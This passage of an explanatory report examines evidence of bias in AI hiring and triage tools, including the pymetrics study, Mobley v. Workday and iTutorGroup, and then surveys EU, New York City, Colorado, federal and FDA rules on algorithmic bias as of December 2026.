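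These disparities arose even though the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. They don't prove that the output was biased as defined here, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation, but an employer may still defend the process as necessary for the job. The study also can't show whether the employers would have been fairer without the software.

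About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the number of people affected, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race.

### Repeated rejection through a shared vendor

People apply to several employers partly in the hope that one will see something another missed. Of those who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were recommended for none, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and still found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

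One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so an applicant who did poorly for one employer was judged on the same results by the next. The company also had 42 models that served more than one employer. An applicant rejected by such a model at one company would also be rejected by it at another, though few people applied to both.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejection there was no more common than chance would predict, which they take as a sign that a shared vendor causes the excess at pymetrics. However, the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even employers who decided independently would tend to reject the same weak applicants. Some of the excess may therefore reflect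 real differences between applicants, which Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge they could not measure.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to jobs that overlapped with their real applications. People then had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

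### What carries over to language models

The percentages from pymetrics don't apply to language models, which process résumés instead of game results. But an auditor who tests any hiring tool on pooled data can miss adverse impact in single jobs, so testing each job separately is useful whatever kind of model the tool uses.

Repeated rejection could be more or less common with language models. The pymetrics system usually had a separate model for each client, while many competing products can run on the same language model and share its errors. But employers give these products different instructions, and random variation makes the answers less alike. The pymetrics data end in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show which is true.

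OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to real users' requests when the user's name suggested a man or a woman, or a particular ethnic group. A language model made the comparisons so that staff did not have to read private conversations. The quality of the answers did not differ overall. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about one response in 1,000 on average, and more often in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. When asked for simple "ECE" projects, GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested early childhood education to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering to William.

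The result is reassuring about ordinary chat in 2024 but offers little evidence about critical applications. It concerns how ChatGPT treats the user, not how it judges a patient or applicant the user describes. A search for harmful stereotypes would also miss an answer that is less urgent for one group, such as an ESI 3 rating with a plausible explanation.

Developers also report bias tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. The 2025 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer, and the model should say so rather than rely on a stereotype. High scores are weak evidence that a model's decisions will be unbiased, since GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on a similar standard test but still showed strong stereotypes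 when it sorted words. BBQ doesn't test how a model assigns urgency levels, makes shortlists or decides on loans, so a hospital or bank can't use the score in place of its own audit.

### Lawsuits and proven cases

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most prominent US lawsuit over AI hiring, Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there.

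On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject further classes that could include millions of people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

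The disputed features compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application fits, and find past applicants for recruiters. These matching and search tools are closer to the ranking models that Wilson and Caliskan tested than to a chatbot that writes a recommendation.

In an earlier case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing. The software applied fixed age limits and did not use generative AI.

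The table separates what researchers or courts have established from what people allege or fear.

| System | State of the evidence | Generative? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that chose patients for extra care | Researchers measured a racial disparity against patients' actual illnesses | No |
| pymetrics | Researchers measured adverse impact, but not whether it was justified | No |
| iTutorGroup | Allegation, settled without an admission | No |
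| Workday | Allegation, with no ruling on discrimination | Filings describe matching and search |
| Suspect images in Goodyear, Arizona | Critics' concern, with no measurement of bias | Yes |

The only generative system in the table has the weakest evidence of harm. The case that biased generative output endangers people therefore rests mainly on experiments with models and on proven failures of older systems. This is not evidence that no harm has occurred, because harm of this kind is unusually hard to detect.

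### Why a single case rarely reveals bias

A rejected applicant does not know what the same software would have decided about someone else. In the iTutorGroup case, the EEOC alleged that an applicant who was turned down applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. Her second application was in effect a counterfactual audit. Patients can't run this kind of test. A woman with chest pain who waits too long can't find out whether she would have been seen sooner if she were a man.

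Even someone who knows a system is biased usually can't show that the bias affected them. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass a first screening, about the gap that the Bocconi study found in some male-dominated occupations. Of the 55 women who fail, about 5 would have passed if they were men, so the chance that any one of them failed because of her sex is around 9%. A court that asks whether discrimination was more likely than not would have to reject each woman's claim, even though bias had excluded several of them.

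Reporting systems share this limitation. Manufacturers report medical device injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) one event at a time. A report might describe a triage error, such as sending a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room, but only a comparison across many patients could show that the error happens more often to women. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to cover dramatic events than small differences in a score.

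Such a comparison also requires data on people's race and sex. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, reports that the US EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to stop collecting this data on companies' workers. The commission had used the data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. AI audits will lose some useful information, but the loss is limited because the reports covered employees, not rejected applicants, and did not follow anyone from one employer to another.

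### Different legal views of bias

Some laws treat bias as discrimination, which is assessed by comparing outcomes between groups, and let people harmed by it bring a claim. Others treat it as a defect in a product or its data and require the developer to look for it before anyone is harmed. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Main view of bias |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Product safety and data quality |
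| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Discrimination |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Discrimination, left to older laws |
| US federal employment policy | Agencies are withdrawing rules on unintended bias | Discrimination, mainly if intended |
| US federal rules on buying AI | Executive order of July 2025 | Lack of accuracy and ideological neutrality |
| US medical-device rules | In force | Product safety |

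### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates machinery or toys. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, emergency patient triage and the ranking of emergency calls for dispatch. Developers of such systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to correct them. They must also design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight, and account for people's tendency to trust its output too much. A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a triage system can become subject to the developer's duties.

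None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products, as the trade association Leaseurope explains. In the meantime, older EU equality law still covers hiring, whatever tool employers use, but it mostly helps people after they have been harmed.

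The same amendment makes testing easier. To compare ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know who belongs to each one, and EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City already bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool's results for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish them and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit need not cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley is suing.

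The pymetrics study also shows how pooled data can hide adverse impact in individual positions. The city lets vendors combine data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that its official example appears to merge all positions as well. A vendor with pooled ratios of 0.90 and 0.91 could publish a clean audit even though more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact.

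Many employers also decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover their tool, and publish nothing. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but the city has seldom looked for violations. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller's office reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems, where the city had found one.

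### Colorado's retreat from a duty to prevent bias

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before that duty took effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops it, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could still delay the new law.

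The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and some other services. An organisation that uses one must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the person may then correct wrong data and ask for human review where this is "commercially reasonable". Organisations must keep records for at least three years, but the law does not require them to test whether the tool treats groups equally.

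People who suspect discrimination have to rely on the state's existing anti-discrimination law. The new act clarifies who pays by dividing fault between the developer and the organisation using the tool, and by ruling out the defence that the software made the decision. A similar rule for employers took effect in Connecticut on October 1, 2026, according to Mills.

Several of the harms discussed in earlier sections fall outside the Colorado law:

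- Hospitals and other health-care providers in the state are largely exempt, except as employers. They owe patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, and more specific information only when they use a tool to determine who is eligible for financial assistance.
- Medical devices under FDA oversight are exempt.
- A tool that only summarises information for a human reader does not count, so a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could escape the law.
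- A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or sets it up for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them. A manager who pastes résumés into one anyway leaves the chatbot's developer with no duties under the act.

The law sets a stricter standard for human review than for its other duties. The reviewer must have training, authority to overrule the system and access to the evidence, and must not "default to the system output". Experiments with recruiters and clinicians suggest that reviewers could have all three and still default to the output without the organisation noticing.

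Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and until 2030 must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the attorney general plans to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Biased output from a language model is seldom intentional or obvious, so it will probably not be an early priority.

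California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and give employers more reason to test. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that businesses must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human. An employer is exempt from this requirement if it uses the tool only to assess ability for a hiring decision and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer would struggle to show this without an audit. But the rules apply only where the tool makes the decision without meaningful human involvement, and many hiring tools just advise a recruiter.

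### US federal policy

Federal law recognises two kinds of job discrimination. The National Law Review defines disparate treatment as deliberately treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact as a neutral practice that harms one group more than others, which can be illegal even without intent. Bias in AI usually falls under disparate impact, since an employer who buys a biased model rarely means to discriminate.

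The Trump administration is withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. An April 2025 executive order directed the EEOC to stop pursuing such claims, including by dropping lawsuits, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact rules are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. In December the commission approved a final rule rescinding its guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

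Employers who stop testing would be taking a risk, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and neither an agency nor a Justice Department opinion can repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a danger to employers for similar reasons. Other agencies can also keep using the rescinded guidelines, according to an EEOC statement quoted in the National Law Review. But applicants must now find and prove a pattern without the agency's help, and few can get the data to do it.

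The federal government uses the word "bias" in another sense when it buys language models. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats efforts to promote diversity as a source of distortion. It is meant to prevent failures such as Google's pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers. Accurate decisions often treat groups equally, as in the chest-pain case, where the correct level is the same for both patients. But a model could pass a test of political neutrality and still underrate women's heart attacks, because the order does not call for comparing the model's decisions between groups.

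### Medical devices

The FDA treats bias as a question of whether a device is safe and effective for the people who will use it. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommended that makers of AI devices report performance separately for groups such as men and women, and plan how to monitor performance after the device goes on sale. Comparing groups is a better way to find bias than reporting single events, because a maker can detect a difference in miss rates between men and women before a patient is harmed.

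Whether a triage model counts as a device depends on how the hospital uses it. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the recommendation itself. A developer could argue that a nurse can check the model's explanation against the patient's notes, but the nurse may not have time in a crowded emergency department. The experiments on hiring and loans also found that a model's explanation may not reveal what influenced its answer.

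A 2024 federal rule, based on the ban on discrimination in health programs, also set duties for hospitals that receive federal money. They had until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or age in decisions about care, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital that audits its triage model before launch would be doing much of what the rule describes. However, the April 2025 executive order told all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which is the form that a model's bias against women with chest pain would most likely take.
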